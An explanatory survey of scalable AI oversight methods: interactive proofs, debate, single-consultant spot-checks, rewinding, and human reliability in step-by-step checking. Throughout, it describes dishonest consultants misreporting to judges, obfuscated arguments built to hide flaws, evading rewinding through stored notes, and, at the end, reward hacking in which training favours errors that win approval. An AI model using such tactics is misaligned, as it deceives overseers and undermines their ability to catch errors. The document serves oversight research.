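### What one consultant can prove about a fully defined task

Interactive proofs can establish much more than the colour of two balls. In 1992, Adi Shamir published a proof that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems for which a judge with limited computing time can check the answer by questioning a single consultant. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, though it may take an extremely long time. One example is working out who wins certain board games on very large boards. Because the two classes are the same, a weak judge can check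 answers that it could never have worked out itself, even if the consultant is dishonest and has unlimited computing power.

The proof turns logic into arithmetic. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "*x* and *y*" becomes *x* × *y*, and "*x* or *y*" becomes 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). These formulas give the right results for 0 and 1, but the judge can also evaluate them at other numbers, such as 5 or 17. This helps the judge catch lies because two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, just as two different straight lines cross at most once. If the consultant lies about a polynomial of degree 100, the false polynomial and the true one agree at no more than 100 points. A judge who tests one of a million values at random therefore has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing the lie. As with the coin, the consultant has to state its polynomial before it learns which value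 the judge will test.

Researchers later developed "doubly-efficient" proofs, in which an honest consultant also needs only a realistic amount of computing time. Blockchains already use related proof systems.

### When the task depends on human judgement

This method requires the judge to have a formula for every step of the task. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a model that drafts a long legal contract. Whether each passage is acceptable depends on human judgement, which nobody has a formula for. Theorists represent such a source of answers as an oracle, which anyone can question but nobody can look inside. The web or a laboratory test can also be an oracle. A lawyer can judge passage 12 or passage 13, but the method's arithmetic would require verdicts at values that correspond to no passage.

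A theorem relativizes if it remains true when everyone involved can query the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. IP = PSPACE does not relativize, because it is false relative to some oracles. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites the view of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to matter for AI safety. This rule of thumb does not apply to tasks with a precise automatic check, such as writing a proof in a formal language.

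### Why theorists added a second model

Debate avoids this problem. In their 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with limited computing time can decide any problem in PSPACE by watching two models compete, and this result does relativize. This works because any such problem can be written as a game in which two players take turns making choices and a simple rule determines the winner. Each debater plays one side. The judge only applies the rule at the end, querying the oracle if the rule requires it, so no step needs a formula for the oracle.

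The original theorem assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras replaced this with doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest debater needs little more computing than the task itself would take. In its simplest form, the debate has three steps:

1. The first debater writes out all its work, including the verdict it expects a person to give on each passage.
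2. The second debater points to one step that it considers wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, asking a person at most one question, and the first debater wins if the step is correct.

If a contract has 10,000 passages and number 6,312 is unacceptable, the second debater names it and a lawyer reads one passage. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the contract is. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little of a debate the judge has to read. For a computation made up of *s* elementary operations,

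bits read ≤ log₂(*s*) + 3

For a million operations, this is about 23 bits. About 20 identify the disputed operation, and the other three give its claimed result and two inputs.

### Why a single consultant cannot always do the same

In consultancy, nobody points the judge to passage 6,312. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, proved that no method of questioning can make up for this in general. The "ROM" in the title is the random oracle model, in which the oracle's answers are random and one answer reveals nothing about the others. For some computations of *t* steps, a judge with a single consultant must ask the oracle a number of questions proportional to *t*, which saves little over doing the work without help. This is true for any number of rounds of conversation, even if a dishonest consultant has limited computing power.

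The contract example shows how the proof works. Suppose the contract is acceptable only if the lawyer approves all 10,000 passages. Imagine one lawyer who approves every passage and another who approves every passage except 6,312. If the first lawyer is the oracle, an honest consultant can convince the judge that the contract is acceptable. A dishonest consultant can send the same messages when the second lawyer is the oracle, by pretending that she approves passage 6,312. The judge can tell these cases apart only by asking the lawyer about that passage, and 100 random questions would include it 1% of the time. A judge who asks so few questions must either reject the honest consultant or accept the dishonest one.

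The theorem rules out a method that works for every oracle and every task. Real lawyers, though, do not give random verdicts, and a method can still work if the task or the oracle is regular in some helpful way. Chen and colleagues found two such cases.

### Spot-checking a long contract

In the first case, the conclusion does not depend on any small group of answers. Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same even when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong.

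Suppose a company wants to know whether most of the 10,000 passages in its contract are clear to an ordinary customer. Only 4,000 are, but the consultant claims that most are. To support this claim, it has to misreport more than 1,000 passages. The true conclusion would hold even if 10% of the answers were wrong, so ε is 10%. The check works as follows.

1. The consultant lists all 10,000 passages with a verdict on each. It sends the judge a short digital fingerprint of the list, which commits it to every entry. Changing an entry later would mean finding another list with the same fingerprint, which is computationally infeasible.
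2. The consultant proves that the listed verdicts lead to its conclusion. This part is fully defined, since it involves only counting, so a standard proof works and nobody has to read any passages.
3. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random, in this case 20. The consultant reveals them and proves that they match the fingerprint.
4. A person reads those 20 passages, and the judge rejects the claim if any verdict differs from the list.

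If the conclusion is false, more than a share ε of the entries must be false, so

P(the sample contains no false entry) ≤ (1 − ε)^(2/ε) ≤ e⁻² ≈ 13.5%

The theorem guarantees only that the judge accepts a false claim at most half the time, because the proof rounds up by a wide margin and allows for a tiny chance of breaking the cryptography. A larger sample lowers the risk. The numbers in the table come from the sampling formula.

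| Share of wrong answers the conclusion survives (ε) | Human judgements (2/ε) | Chance of missing every false entry | Judgements needed to lower this to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 12.2% | 44 |
| 1% | 200 | 13.4% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 13.5% | 4,603 |

The formula does not depend on the contract's length, so a contract with a million passages would also need only 20 judgements if ε were 10%. As in the ball test, the consultant has to commit to its list before it learns which passages the judge will check. Otherwise it could tell the truth about the 20 chosen passages and lie about the rest.

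The first version relies on cryptography, but Chen and colleagues also give one that is sound even against a consultant with unlimited computing power. This second version requires more human judgements if some questions depend on answers to earlier ones, and the judge's computing time grows with the total number of questions.

#### Where the spot-check falls short

Chen and colleagues introduce the problem using the example of a contract in which every passage has to be correct, but that task is not robust. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras mention that misplaced commas in laws and contracts have cost companies and governments millions. If one bad passage among 10,000 makes the contract unacceptable, ε is below 0.01% and the formula gives more than 20,000 judgements, so reading the whole contract would take less work.

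Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against individual mistakes, but it does not reduce the number of judgements needed to find a single bad passage. Suppose 101 lawyers would each give a verdict on each of 10,000 passages. To hide one bad passage, the consultant has to misreport 51 of about a million verdicts, or 0.005%. The judge would then need about 40,000 judgements, which is far fewer than a million but four times as many as one lawyer would make by reading everything once.

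Completeness is also a concern, because the theorem lets the consultant question the oracle as often as it needs, while in practice a model would have to predict most of the human verdicts. If an honest consultant mispredicts 2% of them, it passes all 20 checks only 67% of the time, and all 200 checks less than 2% of the time. The judge could tolerate a few mismatches but would then need a larger sample. The person who answers the checks may also make mistakes.

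### Oracles with algebraic structure

In the second case, the oracle itself is a polynomial of fairly low degree. The task does not have to be robust, and the judge needs to ask the oracle only one question.

The consultant commits to two polynomials, G for the questions it asked and F for the answers it received, so that question 7 is G(7) and its answer is F(7). It proves that these questions and answers lead to its conclusion. The judge then picks a random value *u*, asks the consultant for G(*u*) and F(*u*), and asks the oracle whether F(*u*) is the right answer to G(*u*). If even one of a million answers is false, F differs from the correct polynomial at almost every value, so a single random test almost certainly detects the error.

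However, *u* will almost never be the number of a real question, so the oracle has to answer questions nobody would ordinarily ask. A standard mathematical extension makes this possible for a database but not for a lawyer. Chen and colleagues present the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn. For now, the result is more relevant to checking claims about large datasets than to replacing human judgement.

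### Rewinding the consultant

A judge can return an AI model to an earlier state, which is impossible with a human adviser. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), the judge saves the model's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks a different one. The model has no memory of the other questions, so its answer to each one cannot depend on the rest. This has the same effect as the fingerprint without using cryptography. The judge still needs a robust task and a number of human judgements proportional to 1/ε, but after a single preparatory step, the judge's computing time no longer grows with the size of the task.

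Rewinding also addresses a weakness of the revision loop, which is that the consultant learns from each objection what the judge checks. A chatbot user can do something similar by going back to an earlier message and asking a different question. The guarantee fails if the model can store notes somewhere the judge does not rewind, which is a real possibility for models with long-term memory or file access.

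Guan and colleagues tested their method on computations with up to 67 million oracle calls. The judge needed a median of about 76 calls to keep the chance of accepting a false result below one in a trillion. Checking the largest computation took an eighth as long as running it directly, but checking was slower than direct computation below about seven million calls. The oracle was a small program that recognises handwritten digits, so the experiment shows that the method runs efficiently but doesn't establish that real oversight tasks are robust enough for it.

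The protocol in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) requires neither robustness nor an honest opponent. The oracle digitally signs every answer, and the consultant proves that it used only signed answers. The paper is mainly about checking a conclusion without revealing confidential data, such as medical records. Signatures can work well if the oracle is a laboratory or a database. If the oracle is a person, that person has to make and sign every judgement the task requires, so the judge has less to do but the total human work does not fall.

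### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Doubly-efficient debate requires the first debater to write out all its work in steps that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a model may reach an answer quickly through learned shortcuts, while a version that people can follow may be too long to write down. Recursive debate tries to avoid writing out all the work by having the first debater split its claim into a few subclaims. The second debater picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until the disputed point is small enough for a person to judge.

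This works only if the second debater can tell which subclaim is false. It can't do so in an obfuscated argument, which Barnes and Christiano describe in *Debate update* as a long argument with a few flaws. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows where the flaws are.

They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose prime factors nobody is known to have found. Quick tests prove that it has factors without revealing them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, and offers two subclaims: that it has no prime factor below some number X, and that it has none above X. At least one subclaim must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably say which would be well on the way to factoring the number. The honest debater can therefore say only that there must be a mistake somewhere.

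Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge, because the two sides' arguments look so different. They were more worried by their experiments with human debaters, where they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they studied. The dishonest debater, defending a wrong answer, repeatedly picks a subclaim that sounds reasonable, would help the case if true and has about an even chance of being true. After enough of these, the debater has either reached a true claim to defend or collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything. Honest arguments about the same questions also depended on many steps, so a dishonest opponent could just as easily say that they must contain a mistake somewhere. The judge has no obvious way to tell an honest argument of this kind from an obfuscated one.

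Researchers have concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for someone to find a single flaw in it, or robust enough to fail only when it has many flaws. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) treats obfuscated arguments as the main way a debate protocol could fail to give the right result.

#### Robustness in debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the second debater gives a probability for each subclaim instead of having to find the false one. The first debater then has to show that one of these probabilities is too high or too low. If neither can locate the flaw, the second debater wins, so an obfuscated argument no longer succeeds. But a correct argument also loses if its conclusion depends on very small changes in the probabilities. The researchers therefore require that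 the honest debater can find at least one stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't depend on such small changes. The first version of their main theorem defined stability incorrectly, and a later version fixed the error.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses the same condition in a simpler protocol that gives a guarantee for each question instead of an average over many. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and the first debater says that 66 do. If the claim is false, no more than 49 papers support it, so the debater has misreported at least 17 of the 66. Checking one of the 66 at random then has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing a lie. If the debater says that only 50 papers support the claim, there may be just one lie, and finding it could mean checking all 50. The protocol therefore lets the second debater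 win by showing that a single misreported paper could change the answer.

Each paper may itself rest on 99 subclaims, and each of those on 99 more. Three levels give 970,299 points at the bottom. If the second debater has a one-in-four chance of picking a false subclaim at each level, a single debate reaches a false point with probability 1/64. About 290 repetitions, each ending in one human judgement, would expose the lie 99% of the time. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do fundamentally better on the same problem. They note that Chen and colleagues' robustness condition is a special case of theirs for a single step, although neither set of results fully covers the other.

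### What each method asks the judge to assume

If a contract has one fatal clause and the second debater can find it, debate has a clear advantage because the judge only has to assess that clause, while a judge with a single consultant may have to read the whole contract. If neither debater can find the clause, the second debater does little more than sample at random, and debate also needs something like robustness.

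According to Chen and colleagues, debate also requires that both models have the right incentives to argue, that they be equally able, and that one of them be truthful. The last requirement is the most worrying, because people need oversight most when they do not know whether they can trust any of their models. Two copies of the same model are equally able, but they may share a blind spot. Debate has improved judges' accuracy in some experiments, which gives these assumptions some support, but in most of those experiments researchers had instructed the models to oppose each other.

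The single-consultant results require no trust in any model, but they do require either a task whose conclusion holds even if many answers are wrong, or an oracle with a structure that human judgement is unlikely to have. People can at least study in advance whether a task is robust, whereas a model's honesty is what oversight is supposed to establish. But Chen and colleagues do not establish which realistic oversight tasks would qualify, and fragile tasks may be the ones where an error does the most harm.

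Their model also assumes that the judge has a full description of the procedure that would settle the question and lacks only the time to carry it out. The company, for example, knows it could answer its question by showing all 10,000 passages to customers. But someone who asks a model how to treat a rare illness may not know any procedure for finding the answer, and Chen and colleagues list this case among their open problems.

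## Acceptance by small checks that a fallible person can carry out

Chen and colleagues treat human verdicts as correct by definition and try to use as few of them as possible. Zhang and colleagues consider a more ordinary situation, in which a person questions one model, carries out checks and gets some of them wrong. They work out how many small checks this person must complete before accepting a claim, and whether someone who makes mistakes can complete that many.

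The judge checks the claim itself, not how the model arrived at it, which people are poor at working out. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025), 80 people read the steps that models had written while solving simple arithmetic problems, and picked which of four earlier steps had influenced a later one. The researchers had found the answer by removing earlier steps one at a time and having the model write the later step again. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The conference organiser can check whether Lee's two sessions overlap without working out how the model reached its answer.

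### What one check is worth

Before the conversation starts, the organiser lists every requirement that a conflict-free schedule must meet. In each round, the organiser draws one requirement at random and asks the consultant for the relevant records. The check passes if the cited records match the originals and the requirement holds. The schedule, the records and the list stay fixed, so the consultant can't influence what the organiser checks.

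This is an evidence check, meaning that a false claim has a known chance of failing it, whatever the consultant says. The organiser may also ask for explanations, but they don't count towards acceptance.

Three probabilities describe a round:

- *q* is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the judge carries out correctly. If a schedule breaks one of 100 requirements, a random draw misses it 99% of the time, so *q* is 0.99.
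- *c* is the lowest chance that the judge carries out the check correctly.
- *a* is the lowest chance that an honest consultant gives an adequate answer, for instance by citing the right record.

For a check to expose a false claim, it is enough that the judge carries it out correctly and that it happens to hit a fault. The chance of both is at least *c* × (1 − *q*). A judge who botches the check might still reject the claim by luck, but the guarantee can't rely on that, so it assumes that every botched check passes. This gives

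P(a false claim passes the check) ≤ 1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

With *q* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.9, the limit is 55%, compared with 50% for a perfect judge. The limit does not depend on the consultant's reliability, *a*, because it has to hold for any answer, including a dishonest one.

### The rule and its two guarantees

The judge keeps a running total of evidence, which starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by 1 / (1 − *c*(1 − *q*)). The judge accepts the claim when the total reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk of false acceptance the judge is willing to take. The judge rejects the claim as soon as one check fails or the rounds run out, so a rejection doesn't show that the claim is false.

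In the example with a 55% limit, each pass multiplies the total by about 1.82. If δ is 5%, the total has to reach 20. Five passes bring it to 19.9, so the judge needs a sixth.

Under the first theorem, the judge accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, whatever the consultant does. The theorem rests on the fair-bet argument behind the e-process. If a false claim passes a check at most 55% of the time, multiplying the total by 1/0.55 after a pass and setting it to zero after a failure cannot increase it on average. The total therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.

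Although the rounds need not be independent, the theorem requires the limit on each check to hold whatever has been said in the conversation so far. This is why the organiser keeps drawing at random. A consultant that has learned what the organiser checked in the first five rounds still can't predict what will be checked in the sixth.

The second theorem concerns true claims. If the consultant is honest and the total can reach the threshold within *K* rounds,

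P(the judge accepts a true claim) ≥ (*a*₁ × *c*₁) × (*a*₂ × *c*₂) × … × (*a*_K × *c*_K)

The claim is sure to survive if, in every round, the consultant answers adequately and the judge makes no mistake. With a perfectly reliable consultant and a judge who is right 90% of the time, the chance of surviving six rounds is only guaranteed to be at least 0.9⁶, or 53%. This judge might reject almost half of all sound claims.

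### Reviews that are too short or too long

Every extra check makes a false claim less likely to get through, but also gives a true claim another chance to fail. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a judge who wants to accept at most 10% of false claims and at least 80% of true ones. The consultant always answers adequately, and a false claim passes a correct check at most 20% of the time. The judge is right 98.5% of the time in the first round, and fatigue lowers this by 0.1 percentage points in each later round.

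One check is not enough, because a false claim could pass it 21.2% of the time. Two checks lower this to 4.5%. A true claim still has at least an 80.1% chance of passing eleven checks, but a twelfth lowers that minimum to 78.0%. Any number of checks from 2 to 11 therefore meets both targets.

This example treats the judge's reliability as given, but someone with one afternoon has less time for each check when there are more checks. Zhang and colleagues therefore model *c* as rising with effort and expertise and falling with how much the person must read and remember. In their example, a budget of 20 units of effort allows 2 to 4 checks, and a budget of 180 allows 2 to 10. They chose the formula and its values for illustration, without data on real reviewers.

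### Five small checks against one large one

Small checks can work better than a complete check that is harder to carry out. Suppose the consultant claims that multiplying two matrices, A and B, gives C, where each matrix is a table of numbers with 20 rows and 20 columns. The judge could multiply A and B again and compare every entry. If done correctly, this exposes any error, so *q* is zero. But Zhang and colleagues assume that the judge, who has a calculating tool, does this correctly only 93.8% of the time.

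A test published by Freivalds in 1977 avoids the full multiplication:

1. Toss a coin for each of the 20 columns.
2. Add up the columns of C whose coins landed heads.
3. Add up the same columns of B, and multiply A by the result.
4. Compare the two answers, which are always equal if C is correct.

Suppose column 7 of C contains an error. Once the other 19 coins have landed, the coin for column 7 decides whether that column is included in the sum. The total error differs between the two cases, so it can cancel out in at most one of them. The test therefore catches a wrong C at least half the time.

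The judge wants to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. Zhang and colleagues assume that the judge gets about 99% of the small tests right, because each needs little attention, and that an honest consultant answers adequately 99% of the time. Their formulas then give the following limits.

| Review | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
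| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Four random tests | 6.5% | 92.9% |
| Five random tests | 3.3% | 91.1% |
| Six random tests | 1.7% | 86.6% |

Only the review with five tests meets both targets. The full multiplication misses one, even though it would be a perfect check if carried out without mistakes.

The result depends heavily on the assumed reliability of each method. If the full multiplication put half as much load on the judge, the model would limit false acceptance to 3.4% and guarantee 96.6% true acceptance, so one large check would be enough. The example also provides little evidence about the value of conversation, because the judge's tool recalculates everything the consultant reports, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge could run the test on a submitted result without asking the consultant anything.

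### Why the schedule needs too many checks

The method works much less well for the schedule in the second example, which is for a conference with ten sessions. The organiser has to check each session against the availability of its speakers and room, and each of the 45 pairs of sessions once for a shared speaker and once for a shared room. That makes 100 requirements. The organiser carries out 90% of checks correctly, wants δ to be 5%, and has time for 20 checks.

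Zhang and colleagues first consider a mixed design. In each round, there is a 20% chance that the organiser draws a requirement at random. Otherwise, the organiser follows up on whatever looks suspicious, and the consultant can't tell which kind of question it is answering. The follow-up questions may be useful in practice, but the guarantee gives them no credit because a clever consultant could steer them away from the conflict. The chance of catching a single conflict in any round is therefore only guaranteed to be

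0.9 × 0.2 × 1/100 = 0.18%

At that rate, the organiser needs 1,663 passed checks to accept the schedule. With random draws, the chance is 0.9% per round, and the organiser still needs 332 passes. After 20 passes, the total would have risen only from 1 to 1.2, far short of the required 20. An organiser who followed the rule would therefore reject every schedule, whether or not it had conflicts.

Even with time for 332 checks, an organiser who makes a mistake in one check out of ten would almost certainly reject a sound schedule. Going through the list once would take 100 checks and, if the organiser made no mistakes, would show whether the schedule was sound. Random checking takes longer because it repeats requirements the organiser has already checked. For the conference with 60 sessions, the same way of counting gives 3,600 requirements, and random checking would take about 12,000 passed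 checks.

### Which tasks suit the method

The probability that a single check exposes a false claim matters most. The table applies the two theorems to a judge who is right 99% of the time and a consultant that always answers adequately, with δ set to 5%.

| Chance that a correct check exposes a false claim (1 − *q*) | Passed checks needed | True claims accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 302 | 5% |
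| 5% | 60 | 55% |
| 10% | 29 | 75% |
| 20% | 14 | 87% |
| 50% | 5 | 95% |

With a budget of 20 checks and a target of 80% true acceptance, the method works only in the last two rows. This judge can use it only if a false claim fails at least about one check in seven.

The robust claims that Chen and colleagues require can have this property, because a consultant must misreport many details to defend a false one. A claim that a schedule has no conflicts lacks this property, because a single conflict makes the claim false.

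The matrix product is just as fragile, because one wrong entry out of 400 makes the claim false. If the judge recalculated entries at random, each check would have only a 1 in 400 chance of finding the error. Testing the sum of randomly chosen columns instead would reveal the same error half the time. The method can therefore work for a fragile claim if a test spreads each fault over many checks, but such tests exist mainly for problems with a precise mathematical structure. For a schedule, a short program that compares every pair of sessions would be more sensible.

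### Revised answers

A revised schedule needs a new review, with the evidence reset to 1. If the revision is also faulty, there is again a chance that the judge will wrongly accept it.

Zhang and colleagues do not extend their theorems to repeated revisions, but the risks of separate reviews add up in the same way as those of repeated looks at an answer. For *k* reviews with risks δ₁ to δ_k,

P(the judge accepts a false version) ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_k

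Five reviews at 1% each therefore keep the total risk of accepting a false version within 5%, whether or not the reviews are independent. If they are independent, the highest possible risk is 4.9%. With five reviews at 5% each, the total risk could be as high as 25%. Reviewing the same schedule again after a rejection counts as another review, because the reviewer may miss the same faults this time.

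Stricter reviews take more work. Lowering δ from 5% to 1% raises the threshold from 20 to 100, so the judge would need seven tests of the matrix product instead of five. Under Zhang and colleagues' effort model, the guaranteed chance of accepting a correct product would then fall to about 81%, below the 90% target. A review that meets the target for a single answer may therefore miss it once the judge allows for four revisions.

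A judge who doesn't want to limit the number of revisions in advance can allow a risk of 2.5% for the first review and halve it for each later one, so that the total never exceeds 5%. The threshold then doubles with each revision. For the matrix product, this adds only about one test per revision, because each passed test also roughly doubles the evidence. For the ten-session schedule with random draws, each revision would add about 77 checks.

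### Claims without a definite answer

The method applies only to claims that are definitely true or false and that a person can test. It can be used for "no speaker has two sessions at once" but not for "this is the best order for the talks". Zhang and colleagues also exclude creative work, contested judgements and claims whose evidence is unavailable. Even for a suitable claim, the guarantee covers only what the judge has written down. If the record of Lee's availability is out of date, a schedule can pass every check and still give Lee a session at a time when Lee is unavailable.

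Safety research contains many questions of the excluded kind. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding whether a set of experiments shows that a new model is safe. They warn that such a conclusion can be badly wrong even if every piece of evidence is correct, because the evidence may share a hidden assumption.

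Zhang and colleagues can multiply the evidence from successive checks because each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the earlier checks found. This isn't true of ten experiments that rely on the same doubtful assumption. If the assumption is wrong, all ten may support the same wrong conclusion, and multiplying their evidence would make a judge far too confident.

### How reliably people judge small steps

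Nobody has measured *c* or *a* for this method. In the paper's simulations, language models played both roles and the judge ran no evidence checks. Measuring *c* is difficult because the theorems require a lower limit that holds in every round and for every answer the consultant might give. An average success rate is not enough because a consultant could present accurate records in a way that makes a particular comparison hard to get right.

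In a related experiment, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, the research organisation Ought (2020) tested step-by-step judging. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false. The expert then supported the claim with up to two levels of argument, in which quotations backed smaller claims and these backed the main one. A second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step and estimated how likely its conclusion was to be true. If the combined estimate for any step was too low, the whole argument failed.

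The analysis covers 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, and uses 2,722 judgements. With the best settings for the two-level arguments, the method accepted 10 of the true claims and 1 of the false ones. But the researchers chose these settings after seeing the data, and small changes made the results much worse. Under the settings they used to study mistakes, the method accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and on most steps their average estimate was above 50% even when the claim was false.

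In eight of the nine false acceptances, judges failed to notice that key evidence was missing. In one case, the claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and in the quotations the reviewer called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, but the evidence for that was spread through the review and hard to fit into a short quotation. Even a careful judge might have passed this step, so in Zhang and colleagues' terms the problem was a high *q* as well as a low *c*. Dividing an argument into steps does not ensure that one of them will expose a false conclusion.

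Ought also found overly complex steps in eight of the nine cases. Ought's own staff wrote the claims and arguments and chose claims that suited this format, so the results may not apply to other material.

#### Finding the wrong step in a short solution

More recent studies use arithmetic and logic problems, where a step is clearly right or wrong. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 students ten solutions to school mathematics problems, each with four to seven steps. Students who read plain text judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly and found the wrong step in 66.1% of the faulty ones. Students who saw the steps as an interactive diagram judged 85.6% correctly and found the wrong step in 85.2% of the faulty ones.

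Nine of the ten solutions contained an error, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the study also provides little evidence of how often people reject correct solutions. That rate matters for Zhang and colleagues' method because a single false alarm ends the review.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, also measured false alarms. They showed 50 people GPT-5 solutions, averaging about four steps each, in six formats. Depending on the format, participants found the wrong step in 52.2% to 95.5% of faulty solutions and reported an error in 7.7% to 20.8% of correct ones. Ordinary step-by-step text did best on both measures. Participants slightly preferred a format that starts with an explicit plan, but with it they found only 57.1% of errors and raised false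 alarms on 19.2% of correct solutions.

Even a false alarm rate of 7.7% would be too high for a long review. If each check had that rate, a true claim would pass five checks in a row 67% of the time and eleven in a row only 41% of the time.

Plain text was the worst format in the first study and the best in the second. The studies compared it with different alternatives, and the second had few judgements for each format, so the results don't necessarily conflict. But they suggest that a designer can't assume that breaking an answer into more visible parts will make people better at checking it. The format alone could determine whether a review meets its targets.

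Experts also disagree about individual errors. *IMProofBench* (2025), a test of research-level mathematics, had several people independently grade AI answers to 18 questions. Pairs of graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 70.4% of the time on whether there was a calculation error and 66.7% on whether the logic was faulty. If two graders made independent mistakes at the same rate, 66.7% agreement would mean each was right about 79% of the time. Some disagreements arose because the second grader didn't know a theorem the model had cited.

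#### Simple records and rare errors

Comparing two entries in a timetable is much easier than judging a proof. Data copying in clinical research offers a rough comparison. According to *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, the average error rate was 0.29% of fields when one person typed in the data and 0.14% when the data were entered twice. It was 6.57% for medical record abstraction, in which staff read patients' records and pick out the relevant facts.

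Even the lower rates would be too high for the ten-session schedule. With random draws, the organiser would need 299 passes. If the organiser made mistakes in 0.29% of checks, a sound schedule could be guaranteed only a 42% chance of surviving them all, or 66% if the rate were 0.14%. Either rate would be easily low enough for a claim that needs five passes.

Reliability may also fall when nearly every check passes. People searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared half the time, 16% when they appeared 10% of the time, and 30% when they appeared 1% of the time. According to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), this happens mainly because people become more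 inclined to answer that there is no target, not because they get worse at telling targets from other items. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that most attempts to correct the problem have had little success.

A schedule with one conflict among 100 requirements is similar, because 99 of the 100 comparisons find no conflict. An organiser who has just seen 60 checks pass may not look closely at the next one. If so, a value of *c* measured on material where half or nine-tenths of the items are faulty would be too high. However, comparing two times is not a visual search. Also, in several of the experiments Caruso and colleagues describe, the effect appeared only when people were told after each answer whether they had been right. A judge in a real review usually doesn't get that feedback.

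Zhang and colleagues propose an experiment in which three groups get the same total time. The first would check a claim in one go, the second would make small checks using a fixed file of evidence, and the third would make the same small checks but request the evidence from the model. Comparing the first two groups would show whether small checks help, and comparing the last two would show whether the conversation adds anything. To estimate *c* for a consultant that is usually right, the researchers would need to use mostly true claims and count missed faults and false alarms separately.

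## What a consultant learns when it is rewarded for convincing the judge

If an organiser accepts a faulty schedule, the mistake affects one conference. If developers use that verdict to train the consultant, the mistake also affects the answers that other people get later. In this training, the consultant writes several answers to each question, the judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the consultant to write more answers like those that scored well.

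RLHF resembles open consultancy because the model chooses its own answer, argues for it and earns a reward that depends on what people think of the result. But in RLHF a reward model usually scores the answer in place of people, those people may care about tone and helpfulness as well as truth, and nobody questions the model before its answer is scored. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model does the judging. According to Elasky and colleagues, the simplest form of RLAIF is close to showing a judge only the question and the proposed answer, and consultancy adds the model's defence of that answer.

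Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards: whether the answer is correct, whether a person with limited time would approve it, and the automatic score that training actually uses. If an error raises only the automatic score, people will probably notice it when they read the answers. If it also wins people's approval, even the developers checking the model can miss it.

### How a missed error spreads

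Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers, 20% of answers with an obvious error and 90% of answers with a particular hidden error. Training will make obvious errors rarer, but it won't favor right answers over those with the hidden error, because both earn the same average reward.

Now suppose the judge accepts 95% of answers with the hidden error, perhaps because an invented statistic sounds more authoritative than an honest estimate. At the start, 60% of the consultant's answers are right, 30% have an obvious error and 10% have the hidden error. In this simplified example, each round of training multiplies the share of each type by its acceptance rate and rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

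| Rounds of training | Right answers | Answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 70% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 20 | 67% | 92% |
| 50 | 29% | 94% |

Accuracy rises while the obvious errors disappear, then falls as hidden errors replace right answers. The judge's approval rises throughout, so a developer who sees only approval can't tell when to stop training. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for a model earning a high reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task well.

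### Measuring whether truth pays

Judge accuracy can be high even if training gives no incentive to tell the truth. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues illustrate this with a judge who believes everything. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose which answer to defend on school mathematics problems, it chose the right one more than 90% of the time, so this judge would be more than 90% accurate. But the model would have received the same reward for defending wrong answers.

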